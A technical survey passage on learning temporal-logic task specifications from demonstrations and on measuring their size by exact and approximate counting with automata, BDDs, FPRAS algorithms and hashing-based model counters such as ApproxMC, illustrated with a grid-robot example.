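Surplus rules also appeared under prior 2 when Shah and colleagues learned formulas from 24 simulated air-combat exercises that an expert had marked as successes or failures. One objective was to lose no more than 25% of friendly aircraft, but the best formula also required shooting down 75% of the enemy fighters and releasing the strike aircraft's weapons. The researchers acknowledge that the objective needed neither, and that the model included them because they often accompanied success. The prior of 0.8 on each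 clause would also have favoured including them.

In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020) compared a learner that saw only demonstrations with one that saw two demonstrations and then asked a teacher to judge behaviours it was unsure about. They ran 200 simulations for each number of questions from one to six, all using the clause count. The two learners ended up about equally confident, but the one that asked questions was closer to the truth. Shah and colleagues tentatively suggest that repeated identical demonstrations had favoured over-constrained formulas. Questions help because a teacher who accepts a table with the spoon placed first gives direct evidence against an extra rule forbidding that order, whatever the rule's size.

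### Learning from subset relations alone

Other methods use neither counting nor clause scores, and check only whether every behaviour that satisfies one specification also satisfies another. Ehlers, Gavran and Neider (2020) observe that a learner given only positive examples needs some setting for how tight its answer should be. Roy and colleagues control tightness by limiting the number of states in an automaton, a limit that comes from a 2018 method by Florent Avellaneda and Alexandre Petrenko.

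Roy and colleagues start with the automaton that accepts everything, then ask a SAT solver for another one within this limit that still accepts all the examples but accepts a strictly smaller set overall. They repeat this from each automaton the solver finds, and return the current one when no stricter one exists. On 28 randomly generated automata, their method needed about a seventh as many rounds as Avellaneda and Petrenko's and took a similar amount of time.

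The comparison is harder for LTL formulas because two formulas may differ only on very long behaviours. Roy and colleagues' guarantee requires checking behaviours up to a length that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the formula. In practice they checked up to length eight and gave up the guarantee. They tested the method on 12 common patterns, with 10,000 examples of each. In five cases the learned formula was at least as strict as the true one. In the other seven it allowed some behaviour that the true formula forbids.

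Subset relations are enough for the robot if "both" is among the candidates, because its set of behaviours lies inside the other three. If the only candidates are "avoid lava" and "reach a charger", neither set contains the other, since a behaviour spent entirely on plain tiles satisfies only the first and one that crosses lava to a charger satisfies only the second. Each then counts as minimal, and the algorithm may return either. The sets contain 16 and 65 behaviours respectively, so comparing sizes would favour "avoid lava" by 67 to 1 after three demonstrations.

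Inclusion can also be too decisive. After a single good demonstration, a subset-minimal learner picks "both" over "avoid lava", although the two are almost the same size. It cannot account for how weak the evidence is, or let a modest prior preference for the simpler rule outweigh it.

### Tightness

When the data are numerical measurements, a natural counterpart to a minimal rule is one whose thresholds fit the data closely. In *TeLEx*, Jha, Tiwari and colleagues learn such rules in signal temporal logic, which adds real-valued signals and time limits to LTL. A user supplies a template with blanks, such as the α in "within six seconds of starting a turn, the speed falls to α or below", and the program fills them in.

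The usual measure of how well a recording satisfies such a rule is its margin, called robustness, and maximising it produces useless rules. In their example the car slows to 8, so the margin is 0 for α = 8 and 992 for α = 1,000. Jha and colleagues replace the margin r with a score

θ(r) = 1/(r + e^(−βr)) − e^(−r),

which is negative when the recording breaks the rule, peaks just inside the boundary and then falls towards zero. The constant β sets how close to the boundary the peak lies. Since the curve is smooth, standard optimisation methods can climb it, and on a test signal they ran 30 to 100 times faster than a method that did not use gradients.

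The program found that in 221 seconds of driving data, the speed stayed at or below 22.01 whenever the steering angle passed 0.2 in either direction. This limit is almost exactly the highest speed recorded in such turns, so a slightly faster turn would break the rule.

Incomparable rules reappear when a template has two blanks. In the example, the car starts turning at a speed of 14, reaches 10 after four seconds and 8 after six. "Down to 10 within four seconds" and "down to 8 within six seconds" both fit tightly. A car can satisfy only the first by slowing to 10 and staying there, or only the second by braking late but hard. A further constant, γ, sets the weight given to tight time limits relative to tight thresholds. Jha and colleagues note that the problem has many solutions in which no blank can be tightened without loosening another, and they leave for future work a way for users to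 say which blanks matter more.

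## Counting with automata

Clause scores and subset checks avoid computing sizes, but the exact size of many rules is easy to compute using a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). A DFA has a fixed number of states, and each state has exactly one outgoing transition for each kind of tile. The DFA accepts a behaviour if the last transition ends in an accepting state.

For the four-step robot, "reach a charger and never touch lava" needs three states:

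- Clear: the robot has touched neither lava nor a charger. Every behaviour starts here.
- Charged: it has reached a charger and has not touched lava. This is the accepting state.
- Failed: it has touched lava.

From "clear", a plain tile leads back to "clear", a charger leads to "charged", and lava leads to "failed". From "charged", lava leads to "failed", and the other two tiles lead back to "charged". No transition leaves "failed".

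We can count behaviours by recording how many end in each state after each step. One tile leads from "clear" to "charged", and two lead from "charged" back to "charged", so the new number in "charged" is the old number in "clear" plus twice the old number in "charged".

| Steps | Clear | Charged | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
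| 3 | 1 | 7 | 19 | 27 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 65 | 81 |

The "charged" column runs 1, 3, 7, 15, and the last entry matches the count from the first section. The method works because each behaviour follows exactly one path through a DFA, so counting paths counts behaviours, as Arenas, Croquevielle and colleagues (2019) point out in *Efficient Logspace Classes for Enumeration, Counting, and Uniform Generation*. At a hundred steps there are far too many behaviours to list, but the table needs at most nine additions per row, or 900 in all.

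A matrix does the same job. Let each entry be the number of tiles that lead from one state to another, with rows and columns in the order clear, charged, failed:

M = [1 1 1; 0 2 1; 0 0 3].

The top row of Mⁿ then gives the counts after n steps. Squaring M gives a top row of 1, 3, 5, and squaring again gives 1, 15, 65. Repeated squaring reaches M⁶⁴ in six multiplications, and two more give M¹⁰⁰ as M⁶⁴ · M³² · M⁴. The matrix also determines how fast the count grows with n, and this growth rate provides a measure of size for behaviours that never end.

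Rules that depend on order cause no extra trouble. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' grid task forbids a wet robot from recharging until it has crossed a drying tile. Suppose the tiles are charger, water, drying and plain, and any kind may follow any other. The automaton needs the states "dry", "wet" and "failed", and the counts follow two equations:

dry′ = 3 · dry + wet and wet′ = dry + 2 · wet.

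A robot that starts dry has 125 permitted four-step behaviours that end dry and 75 that end wet, so 200 of the 256 possible behaviours obey the rule.

On an actual map, the next tile depends on where the robot is, so the table needs a column for each pair of automaton state and position. A grid of 64 tiles and an automaton with three states need 192 columns. If the columns hold probabilities under random actions instead of counts, the accepting columns sum to the random-satisfaction probability, even when actions have random outcomes.

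### When one behaviour has several runs

A nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA) may have several transitions for the same state and tile, or none. A run is one path through it, and the automaton accepts a behaviour if at least one run ends in an accepting state. NFAs are often much smaller than DFAs for the same rule, but their runs no longer match behaviours one to one.

An NFA for "reach a charger" can have two states, "waiting" and "done", with "done" as the accepting state. Each state loops back to itself on every tile, and a charger also leads from "waiting" to "done". A behaviour with three chargers has three accepting runs, because the move to "done" can happen at any of the three.

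With four steps, the move can happen at any step and the other three tiles can be anything, which gives 4 × 27 = 108 accepting runs. Only 81 behaviours exist, and only 65 of them reach a charger. With twenty steps, there are more than six times as many accepting runs as behaviours.

One possible repair is to pick an accepting run at random, count how many accepting runs its behaviour has, and divide the total number of runs by that count. For the robot, this gives 108 divided by the number of chargers, which averages to the correct 65 over many draws. Arenas and colleagues explain that this fails in general because one behaviour may have exponentially more runs than another, and the average then takes exponentially many draws to settle.

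Counting paths gives the right answer for some unmodified NFAs. Consider the rule "the k-th step from the end was a charger". An NFA for this rule stays in its start state until it reaches some charger, where it may start counting k − 1 further steps. This takes k + 1 states. A run succeeds only if the count starts at the k-th step from the end, so each accepted behaviour has one accepting run. Such automata are called unambiguous, and Arenas and colleagues show that the path-counting method works for them too. Here it gives 3ⁿ⁻¹ behaviours for any length n of at least k, a third of the total.

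A DFA for the same rule needs 2ᵏ states. The behaviour could end at any step, so the current state has to determine which of the last k steps were on a charger. If two different patterns led to the same state, adding the same number of further steps to both could move a position where they differ to k-th from the end. The DFA would then accept both behaviours or reject both, although only one satisfies the rule. For k = 20, the NFA has 21 states and the DFA has 1,048,576. A rule can therefore require a very large DFA even when the rule's own size is easy to work out by hand.

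### How large the automaton can get

The subset construction is the standard way to turn an NFA into a DFA. Each DFA state stands for the set of NFA states a run could be in after reading the input so far. For the "reach a charger" NFA, only two sets occur, {waiting} and {waiting, done}, so the DFA has two states and gives the correct count of 65 behaviours.

An NFA with m states has 2ᵐ subsets of states, and sometimes the equivalent DFA needs a state for each. Baburin and Cotterell (2026), in *Towards A Parametrized Complexity of Determinization*, describe two classic families of NFAs for which the smallest equivalent DFA has exactly 2ᵐ states. They also prove that even roughly estimating the smallest DFA's size is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. Estimating the running time of the subset construction, or of any method that is at least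 as fast on every input, is also PSPACE-hard. A learner with hundreds of candidate rules therefore has no known efficient way in general to predict which will be quick to convert, so it has to start each construction and abandon those that grow too large.

An LTL formula over finite behaviours may require an NFA whose number of states is exponential in the formula's length. Converting that NFA to a DFA can add another exponential, so in the worst case the DFA's size is doubly exponential in the formula's length.

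Size can grow exponentially from formula to NFA even for a task as ordinary as visiting m places in any order. The formula needs one "eventually" clause per place, but even an NFA needs a state for every subset of places visited so far, or 2ᵐ states. Four places, as in Shah and colleagues' simulation, require only 16 states, while twenty require over a million. If the task fixes the order, the states only have to track how many places the agent has visited, so their number grows in proportion to m.

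Both exponentials appear when a robot works in rounds of k yes-or-no steps, with a marker between rounds, and its final round must repeat an earlier one. A formula whose length grows roughly as k² can express this requirement. An NFA can single out one earlier round and compare it with the last. Its states must record which of the 2ᵏ possible rounds was singled out, so their number grows exponentially with k. A DFA needs a separate state for every set of rounds that may have occurred, and there are 2 to the power 2ᵏ such sets, or about 4 billion for k = 5.

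These are worst cases, but each of the robot's four candidate tasks has a DFA with at most three states. Building the DFA and counting exactly is the obvious first step for short rules about avoiding, reaching and ordering.

### Estimating the count from an NFA

When the DFA is too large, the remaining option is to count with the NFA. Exact counting is #P-hard for NFAs, so nobody expects a fast exact method that works for all of them. Arenas and colleagues found the first fully polynomial-time randomised approximation scheme (FPRAS) for the problem. For any chosen relative error ε and failure probability δ, the algorithm returns a number within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ. Its running time is polynomial in the number of states, the length of the behaviours, 1/ε and log(1/δ). The best earlier method took time that grew slightly faster than any polynomial.

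Like the exact method for DFAs, the algorithm works forward one step at a time. For each state, it estimates how many distinct behaviours have a run that reaches that state, and it keeps a random sample of those behaviours. It uses these samples to correct for behaviours that have more than one run to the same state.

The "reach a charger" NFA shows how the correction works between the third and fourth steps. All 27 three-step behaviours can be in "waiting", and 19 of them can also be in "done". A charger at the fourth step leads to "done" from either state, so adding 27 and 19 would count 19 behaviours twice. In a large problem the two sets are too big to list and compare, so the algorithm takes the sample for "waiting" and checks how many of its members also reach "done". Each check only requires running the NFA on one behaviour.

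Suppose that seven of ten sampled behaviours reach both states. The estimated overlap is then 0.7 × 27 = 18.9, and the number of behaviours that reach "done" by a final charger is

27 + 19 − 18.9 = 27.1.

If the final tile is plain or lava, the automaton ends in "done" only if it was already there, so each of these two tile types adds 19. The total is 65.1, and the true count is 65.

The algorithm also draws a new sample of behaviours that reach "done" after four steps, building each one backwards. It picks the last tile with probability proportional to the estimates just obtained (27.1 for a charger and 19 for each of the others). It then estimates how many behaviours remain for each possible previous tile, picks one in the same way, and continues back to the first step. The samples must be large enough to keep errors from building up over many steps, and Arenas and colleagues prove that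 a polynomial number of samples is enough.

The same technique can draw behaviours uniformly from the satisfying set, as strong sampling assumes demonstrators do. It could therefore generate artificial demonstrations for testing an inference method, even when a task has too many behaviours to list.

### From n¹⁷m¹⁷ to a working program

A polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to use. *Towards practical FPRAS for #NFA* (Meel and de Colnet, 2025) gives the first scheme's running time as roughly n¹⁷m¹⁷/ε¹⁴, where n is the number of steps and m is the number of states. *A faster FPRAS for #NFA* (Meel, Chakraborty and Mathur, 2023) reduced this considerably, and Meel and de Colnet reduced it again. The table gives the value of each formula for 100 steps, ten states and a 10% error, leaving out constant factors and the dependence on δ.

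| Algorithm | Running time | For n = 100, m = 10, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Arenas and colleagues | n¹⁷m¹⁷/ε¹⁴ | 10⁶⁵ |
| Meel, Chakraborty and Mathur | (n¹⁰m² + n⁶m³)/ε⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| Meel and de Colnet | n²m³ log(nm)/ε² | 7 × 10⁹ |

By these formulas, the original scheme would take longer than listing all 5 × 10⁴⁷ behaviours of the hundred-step robot. An ordinary computer could carry out the number of steps given by the 2025 bound, provided the constants are not too large.

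Most of the improvement comes from reusing samples. The earlier algorithms built every sampled behaviour from scratch to keep the samples independent, which makes the errors easier to analyse. Meel and de Colnet instead add another tile to the behaviours already sampled at one step. To avoid duplicates, they put the states in a fixed order and accept each extended behaviour only from the first state that could supply it. If "waiting" comes before "done", they do not add a charger to a behaviour sampled at "done", because the sample at "waiting" could already have supplied the same extended behaviour.

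The algorithm thins the samples at random so that every behaviour that reaches a state has the same probability p of being in that state's sample. The size of the sample divided by p is an estimate of the count. Since p is about one over the count, a sample contains about one behaviour on average, and a single estimate is very noisy. The algorithm therefore keeps many samples for each state, averages their estimates in batches and takes the median of the averages. Because the algorithm reuses samples, two behaviours with a long common beginning tend to be kept or dropped together. Meel and de Colnet prove that few enough pairs have long common beginnings for the estimate to remain reliable.

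They did not implement the algorithm, but Heissl, Huynh and colleagues later did in *FastNFA*. The constants mattered a great deal. Even for an error of 80% and a failure probability of 36%, the published settings require about 600,000 samples for each of ten states at each of 100 steps, and nine repetitions of the whole procedure. A direct implementation did worse than brute-force enumeration and failed on most of the test problems.

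Heissl and colleagues calculated the failure probabilities more exactly, so they needed fewer samples and repetitions for the same guarantee. They also skipped sampling on stretches of the automaton with only one route. On 2,172 random automata with 20 to 200 steps, their program solved more than ten times as many problems within five minutes as the direct translation did. On 305 problems small enough to count exactly, its estimates were never off by more than 9%, although the settings allowed errors of up to 80%.

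These tests do not show whether the program is useful for finding the sizes of task specifications. Heissl and colleagues compared it with enumeration but not with the subset construction followed by an exact count. Their largest automata had five times as many states as steps, counting a state separately at each step where it occurs. If those states were spread evenly, each step had about five states, with at most 32 subsets, and the subset construction would have given exact answers quickly. The FPRAS is most useful for NFAs with dozens or hundreds of states whose DFAs are too large to build, and the tests did not single out such cases.

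An FPRAS runs in time polynomial in the number of NFA states, m, but for a task written in LTL, m can be exponential in the length of the formula. The FPRAS avoids the blow-up from converting the NFA to a DFA, but not the earlier one from converting the formula to an NFA. For the task of visiting twenty places in any order, m is at least a million, so the factor m³ in the running time is at least 10¹⁸.

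### Nested tasks and other counting problems

Researchers have extended approximate counting to problems that a plain NFA does not cover. *Counting and Sampling Traces in Regular Languages* (2025) covers automata for which sequences that differ only in the order of independent steps count as one. Other work concerns tasks with nested parts, such as a robot having to stack boxes and then remove them in reverse order. A finite automaton cannot enforce this order if there is no limit on the stack's height, because taller stacks require more states.

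A context-free grammar can express such rules. It builds long sequences from shorter ones. For example, a valid sequence may be two valid sequences in a row, or a valid sequence with "add box A" before it and "remove box A" after it. If the grammar can build each sequence in only one way, we can again count exactly by filling in a table. With a single kind of box, there are 1, 2, 5 and 14 valid sequences of 2, 4, 6 and 8 steps that end with an empty stack. But many grammars can build the same sequence in several ways, which leads to the same overcounting as in NFAs.

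Meel and de Colnet (2024), in *#CFG and #DNNF admit FPRAS*, gave the first FPRAS for counting the sequences of a given length that a grammar generates. They convert the grammar into a network whose nodes either merge two sets of sequences or join each sequence in one set to each in another. At a merging node, the algorithm removes duplicates with the same ordering rule as the NFA algorithm. At a joining node, it combines the samples from both sides and thins out the result. The running time is about N¹⁴n¹⁵/ε⁴ for a network of N nodes and sequences of length n. When N and n are both 100, that is 10⁵⁸ before dividing by ε⁴, so for now the result shows only that the problem has a polynomial-time approximation.

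Hecher and Lanzinger (2025), in *From Alternation to FPRAS*, look for a common reason why these problems can be approximated. An NFA accepts a behaviour if some run succeeds. A grammar also requires that, when it builds a sequence from two parts, both parts are valid. They define a class of counting problems, spanALP, using machines that combine "some branch succeeds" with "all branches succeed", run in polynomial time and use very little memory. Each problem in the class is to count a machine's distinct outputs, however many ways the machine can produce each one. They prove that every problem in the class has an FPRAS, and the class includes counting for both NFAs and context-free grammars.

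A new result shows that an FPRAS can estimate how many different label sequences occur on walks between two given places on a map with labelled connections, even if the labels have to nest properly, like adding and removing boxes. Measuring the size of a robot's task often requires combining a nested task with the layout of a particular environment in this way.

Every problem in spanALP has an FPRAS, but Hecher and Lanzinger do not show that every counting problem with an FPRAS is in spanALP, so exactly which problems have one remains unknown. Some simple-looking problems almost certainly do not. One is counting the ways to set true-or-false variables so that they meet every condition in a list, where each condition has the form "this or that". Checking whether any such assignment exists is easy, but counting them has no FPRAS unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem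 in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

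## Counting with Boolean formulas

A Boolean formula can describe a task briefly even when the automaton for it is enormous. Visiting twenty places in any order takes an automaton with over a million states, but the formula needs only one clause per place, which requires the agent to be there at step 1, or at step 2, and so on. The formula has separate variables for each time step, and the size of the specification is the number of true/false assignments that satisfy it. Computer scientists call this counting problem model counting, or #SAT, and it can be hard even for a short formula.

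### From a temporal rule to a Boolean formula

*A Metric for Linear Temporal Logic* (Íncer Romeo, Lohstroh and colleagues, 2018) turns LTL rules into Boolean formulas for behaviours with a fixed number of steps. Each basic statement gets one variable per step. "Always" joins the conditions for each step with "and", "eventually" joins them with "or", and "next" refers to the variables one step later.

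The four-step robot needs eight variables, lava[1] to lava[4] and charger[1] to charger[4]. If the tile at step t is plain, both variables for that step are false. No tile is both lava and a charger, so the formula must also include ¬(lava[t] ∧ charger[t]) for each step. Of the 2⁸ = 256 possible assignments, 81 meet these four conditions, one for each behaviour.

The rule ¬lava U charger, which allows lava only after the robot has reached a charger, becomes

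charger[1] ∨ (¬lava[1] ∧ (charger[2] ∨ (¬lava[2] ∧ (charger[3] ∨ (¬lava[3] ∧ charger[4]))))).

We can count the formula's solutions by grouping them by the step at which the robot first reaches a charger. Tiles before that step must be plain, while later tiles can be of any type. If the first charger is at step 1, the three remaining tiles give 27 behaviours. A first charger at step 2, 3 or 4 gives 9, 3 or 1, for a total of 40 out of 81, or 49%. Without the four conditions that keep lava and chargers apart, the formula would have 170 solutions out of 256, or 66%, and many of them would put the robot on lava and a charger at once.

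The last step again needs a convention. Íncer Romeo and colleagues treat every basic statement as false after it, so "next, not lava" is true at the last step, whereas Neider and Roy's convention makes it false.

Most counting programs only accept a list of clauses joined by "and", and rewriting a nested formula in that form can make it exponentially longer. Extra variables avoid this. For the until rule, the variable u[t] means that the rule holds from step t onwards, and a constraint makes u[t] true exactly when charger[t] ∨ (¬lava[t] ∧ u[t+1]) is true. The formula's length then grows in proportion to the number of steps. Each behaviour determines every u[t], so the count is still 40.

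When a behaviour does not determine the values of the extra variables, it can be counted more than once. If these variables describe a run of the two-state NFA for "reach a charger", the formula has one solution per accepting run, which again gives 108 instead of 65. Projected model counting solves this by counting only the distinct assignments to a chosen set of variables, here the ones that describe the tiles.

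### How hard counting is

Model counting is #P-complete, which means that it belongs to #P and that a program can translate any other problem in #P into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method that worked for every formula would therefore solve every problem in #P in polynomial time. It would also prove that P = NP, because we could use it to tell whether a formula has a solution by checking whether the count is zero. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

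The converse may not hold, because exact counting might take more than polynomial time even if P = NP. For some problems, finding one solution is easy but counting them all is hard. Suppose that each of n robots can do some of n jobs, and the task is to give every robot a different job. Fast methods can find one such assignment. The number of assignments is the permanent of a table with a 1 wherever a robot can do a job and a 0 elsewhere, and Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that computing it is #P-complete. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2026 show that no polynomial-size circuit built only from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent. But the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that ordinary programs may be more powerful than such circuits, so counting in polynomial time remains possible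 in principle.

Exact counting became faster in theory in October 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI separately refuted the exponential-time hypothesis. The hypothesis held that deciding whether a formula with three variables per clause has a solution takes time 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n and which also counts the solutions. OpenAI's version covers clauses of any fixed length, with an exponent of order n · log log n / √(log n), according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

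With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, that exponent is at least n for every formula with 16 to 65,536 variables, and it falls below n for larger formulas. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the clause-learning method that practical SAT solvers use.

All these results concern the worst case. Even with thousands of variables, a formula's satisfying assignments can be easy to count if the formula has the right structure, and the exact methods below look for such structure.

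### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a flowchart for evaluating a formula. Each node tests one variable and has two exits, one for true and one for false. Every path tests the variables in the same order and ends in "satisfied" or "violated". A full flowchart for eight variables would have 256 paths. A program shrinks the flowchart by merging identical parts and removing any node whose two exits lead to the same place.

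Suppose the diagram for "reach a charger and never touch lava" tests lava[1], charger[1], lava[2], charger[2] and so on. Once the robot has reached a charger, the result depends only on whether it touches lava later, so the paths for reaching a charger early and reaching one late merge. The diagram has 11 nodes for four steps and 299 for a hundred.

Counting starts from the last step and works backwards. The value of a node is the share of assignments to the remaining variables that satisfy the rule, which is the average of the values at its two exits. For example, if a robot has touched neither lava nor a charger and has one step left, lava must be false and charger must be true, so the share is 1/4. With two steps left, lava must be false in the first of them, which happens in half of the assignments. If the robot reaches a charger in that step, half of the assignments for the last step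 satisfy the rule; otherwise, a quarter do. The average of 1/2 and 1/4 is 3/8, and half of that is 3/16. The same calculation gives 7/64 for three steps and 15/256 for four, so the four-step formula has 15 solutions. Each node needs only one calculation, however many paths lead to it.

BDDs can also handle random outcomes with extra variables. Suppose the robot's motor fails to respond one time in four. We can add two variables per step for fair coin flips, and let the motor fail when both are true. If the other variables encode the robot's actions and every assignment is equally likely, the share of assignments that satisfy the rule is its random-satisfaction probability. Coin flips can only approximate a probability such as one third. Ten flips give 341/1,024, about 0.0003 too low. Alternatively, we can replace the plain average at a node with a weighted one.

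Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia used BDDs to encode tasks together with the agent's environment. Because a BDD merges histories whose differences no longer matter, they could often avoid the exponential computation needed to track each history separately.

The size of a BDD can depend heavily on the order of its variables. Suppose a robot makes k yes-or-no moves and must then repeat them exactly. If the diagram tests each move next to its repetition, it needs three nodes per pair, or 60 for k = 20. If it tests the moves in the order they happen, it has to distinguish all 2ᵏ possible first halves before it reaches the second half, so it needs 3 · 2ᵏ − 3 nodes, or about 3.1 million for k = 20. A DFA has the same problem with this rule because it always reads a behaviour from beginning to end.

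Finding the best variable order is NP-hard, so programs use heuristics. One heuristic, called sifting, moves one variable through the order, leaves it where the diagram is smallest, and then does the same with the next variable. For some formulas, such as those for the middle digit of a product of two binary numbers, every order produces an exponentially large diagram.

### Multiplying the parts

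Íncer Romeo and colleagues avoid counting the whole formula when its parts share no variables. They measure the size of a rule as the share of all assignments that satisfy it. If one rule has share f and another has share g, then:

- "not the first" has share 1 − f;
- "both" has share f · g, if the rules share no variables;
- "at least one" has share 1 − (1 − f)(1 − g), under the same condition.

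The same statement at two different steps counts as two different variables. In one of the paper's examples, (a ∧ X b) ∧ (b ∨ X a) ∧ (a ∧ ¬c), the middle part uses b at the first step and a at the second. Neither of these variables appears in the other two parts, so the program can count the middle part alone, and its share is 3/4. The other two parts both use a at the first step, so the program has to count them together. They require three variables to have particular values, which gives a share of 1/8. The share of the whole formula is therefore 3/4 × 1/8 = 3/32. Multiplying the shares of all three parts separately would give 3/64, half the correct answer.

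When two rules share variables, the product can be too high as well as too low. If a rule holds for half of all assignments, so does its negation, and the product is 1/4, but no assignment satisfies both. The bounds that always hold are wider. The share of assignments that satisfy both rules is at most the smaller of f and g, and at least the larger of f + g − 1 and 0. For "reach a charger" and "avoid lava", which 65 and 16 of the 81 behaviours satisfy, these bounds allow 0 to 16 behaviours, and the true number is 15.

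For "p until q", where p and q share no variables and each refers to a single step, we can calculate the share backwards from the last step. If p and q have shares f and g, and the formula has share h from the next step onwards, its share from the current step is 1 − (1 − g)(1 − f · h). When f and g are both 1/2, the share is 1/2 for one step, 5/8 for two, 21/32 for three and 85/128 for four, and it approaches 2/3 as the number of steps grows. The four-step share equals 170/256, the share of the robot's until formula before we ruled out tiles that are both lava and charger. Once we rule them out, the two variables at each step depend on each other and this shortcut no longer works. Íncer Romeo and colleagues extend their measure to behaviours that never end.

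To test how much splitting helps, they measured rules of the form "if r holds at the start, then at some step a group of features all have the same value". Counting the unrolled formula as a whole became intractable even for a few steps. With splitting, the running time grew only linearly with the number of features and steps, because each step has its own variables and the program could count one step and reuse the answer. With four features, for example, 2 of the 16 assignments make them all equal, so the share of six-step behaviours in which they are all equal at some point is 1 − (7/8)⁶, or 55%.

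This test suits the method unusually well. On a real map, a robot's position depends on all its earlier actions, so conditions on different steps share most of their variables and the formula does not split into independent parts.

When Íncer Romeo and colleagues' program cannot divide a formula into independent parts, it calls sharpSAT, a solver that picks a variable, sets it to true and then to false, and counts the solutions in each case. Fixing a variable simplifies the formula and may separate it into independent parts, whose counts the solver multiplies. The solver also stores each part's count in case that part comes up again.

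### Estimating the count with random constraints

If exact counting takes too long, a program can count a small random portion of the solutions and scale up the count. It selects the portion using parity constraints, each of which picks a random subset of the variables and requires either an odd or an even number of them to be true. Each constraint keeps roughly half of the solutions (Li, Jiang and Xue, 2026, *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization*).

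For "reach a charger and never touch lava", one constraint might be that exactly one of charger[1] and charger[3] is true. Eight of the 15 solutions meet it and seven do not. The program counts one of these groups and doubles the result, so its estimate is either 16 or 14. With m constraints there are 2ᵐ groups, called cells, and the program multiplies the number of solutions in one cell by 2ᵐ.

The best-known program of this kind is ApproxMC. Lei, Takisaka and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting*, describe its sixth version, which works as follows:

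1. Use a SAT solver to list solutions one by one, up to a fixed threshold. If the list ends before the threshold, its length is the exact count.
2. Otherwise, draw a random sequence of parity constraints and find the smallest number m of them that leaves fewer solutions than the threshold. Adding a constraint never adds solutions, so the program can search for m without trying every value.
3. Count the solutions that remain and multiply by 2ᵐ. If the cell is unusually empty, use a fixed minimum in place of its count.
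4. Repeat with new constraints and return the median of the estimates.

The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. The program then guarantees that

P(|φ|/(1 + ε) ≤ estimate ≤ (1 + ε) · |φ|) ≥ 1 − δ.

For example, with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count at least 80% of the time.

Suppose the robot takes twenty steps and we want to know how many behaviours reach a charger. The true number is 3²⁰ − 2²⁰, or about 3.49 billion. For ε = 0.8, ApproxMC's usual threshold is 72. A cell would contain about 104 solutions on average with 25 constraints and about 52 with 26, so the program will usually stop at 26. If five repetitions give counts of 47, 58, 55, 44 and 51, the median is 51 and the estimate is 51 · 2²⁶, or about 3.42 billion, which is 2% too low. The individual estimates range from 15% too low to 12% too high.

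The guarantee depends on how much the number of solutions in a cell varies. Random parity constraints ensure that the variance of this number is no larger than its mean. For a mean of 52, the standard deviation is then at most about 7, and by Chebyshev's inequality the estimate has at most a 10% chance of being off by more than a factor of 1.8. The median of five independent estimates is off by that much only if at least three of them are, which has a probability below 1%. The full proof is more complicated because ApproxMC does not fix the number of constraints in advance.

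The guarantee resembles that of the FPRAS for automata, but the running time has no similar bound, because each call to the SAT solver may take exponential time. In practice these calls are often fast. If P = NP, every call would take polynomial time, and so would approximate counting.

A simpler version of the method only checks whether a cell contains any solution. If a formula has many more than 2ᵐ solutions, m constraints will probably leave at least one, and if it has far fewer, they will probably leave none. This finds the count only to within a constant factor, but Li and colleagues tighten the estimate by counting several copies of a formula at once. Forty copies with separate variables make a formula forty times as long, with |φ|⁴⁰ solutions. If the estimate for all forty is wrong by a factor of 16, the estimate for one is wrong by a factor of 16^(1/40), or about 1.07.

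*Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains* (2025) extends counting by hashing from purely Boolean formulas to formulas that also contain real-valued variables.

### Better settings and better constraints

ApproxMC's threshold has usually been

9.84 · (1 + ε/(1 + ε)) · (1 + 1/ε)².

When ε falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the number of solutions the solver may have to find each time it examines a cell rises from 72 to about 1,300. Higher precision therefore takes more computation, but a learner may need it because every demonstration multiplies the likelihood by 1/|φ|.

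Lei and colleagues conclude that earlier researchers chose this formula to simplify the correctness proof, without showing that it makes the program fast. A larger threshold makes each repetition slower but more reliable, so fewer repetitions are needed. They rewrote the proof with the settings left open, found which combinations preserve the guarantee, and searched those for the one expected to need the least computation. Their version, FlexMC, ran 1.65 to 2.46 times as fast as ApproxMC6, depending on ε.

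Thornton (2026), in *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions*, improves the random constraints. Some random constraints do not divide the solutions. For example, all the lava variables are false in every solution of "reach a charger and never touch lava". Requiring an even number of lava[1] and lava[3] to be true therefore keeps all 15 solutions, and doubling gives an estimate of 30. Requiring an odd number keeps none. Several constraints combined can have the same effect even if none of them appears to have it alone.

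Averaged over all random choices of constraints, the variance of the estimate depends only on the number of solutions. Thornton derives an exact formula for this variance and finds that on the outputs of real circuits, individual sets of constraints vary widely, with a few much worse than the rest. He therefore samples some solutions first and rejects any set in which some combination of the constraints has the same value on every sampled solution. The variance then stays within the limit required for the usual guarantee, so the guarantee still holds. In his tests, a counter that used a single set of constraints missed the true count less often with this method, even when the sampled solutions were clustered. The benefit may be smaller for a program that already takes the median of estimates from many sets, since the median discards isolated bad estimates.

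### How solvers perform

The best public comparison of solvers comes from an annual competition. *The Model Counting Competitions 2021-2023* (2025) gives results for projected counting, the variant that ignores auxiliary variables. In 2022 the solver GANAK solved 83 problems when allowed to approximate and 56 when required to be exact. In 2023 the best approximate entry solved 81 problems, while the leading exact solvers, D4 and GPMC, solved 71 and 67.

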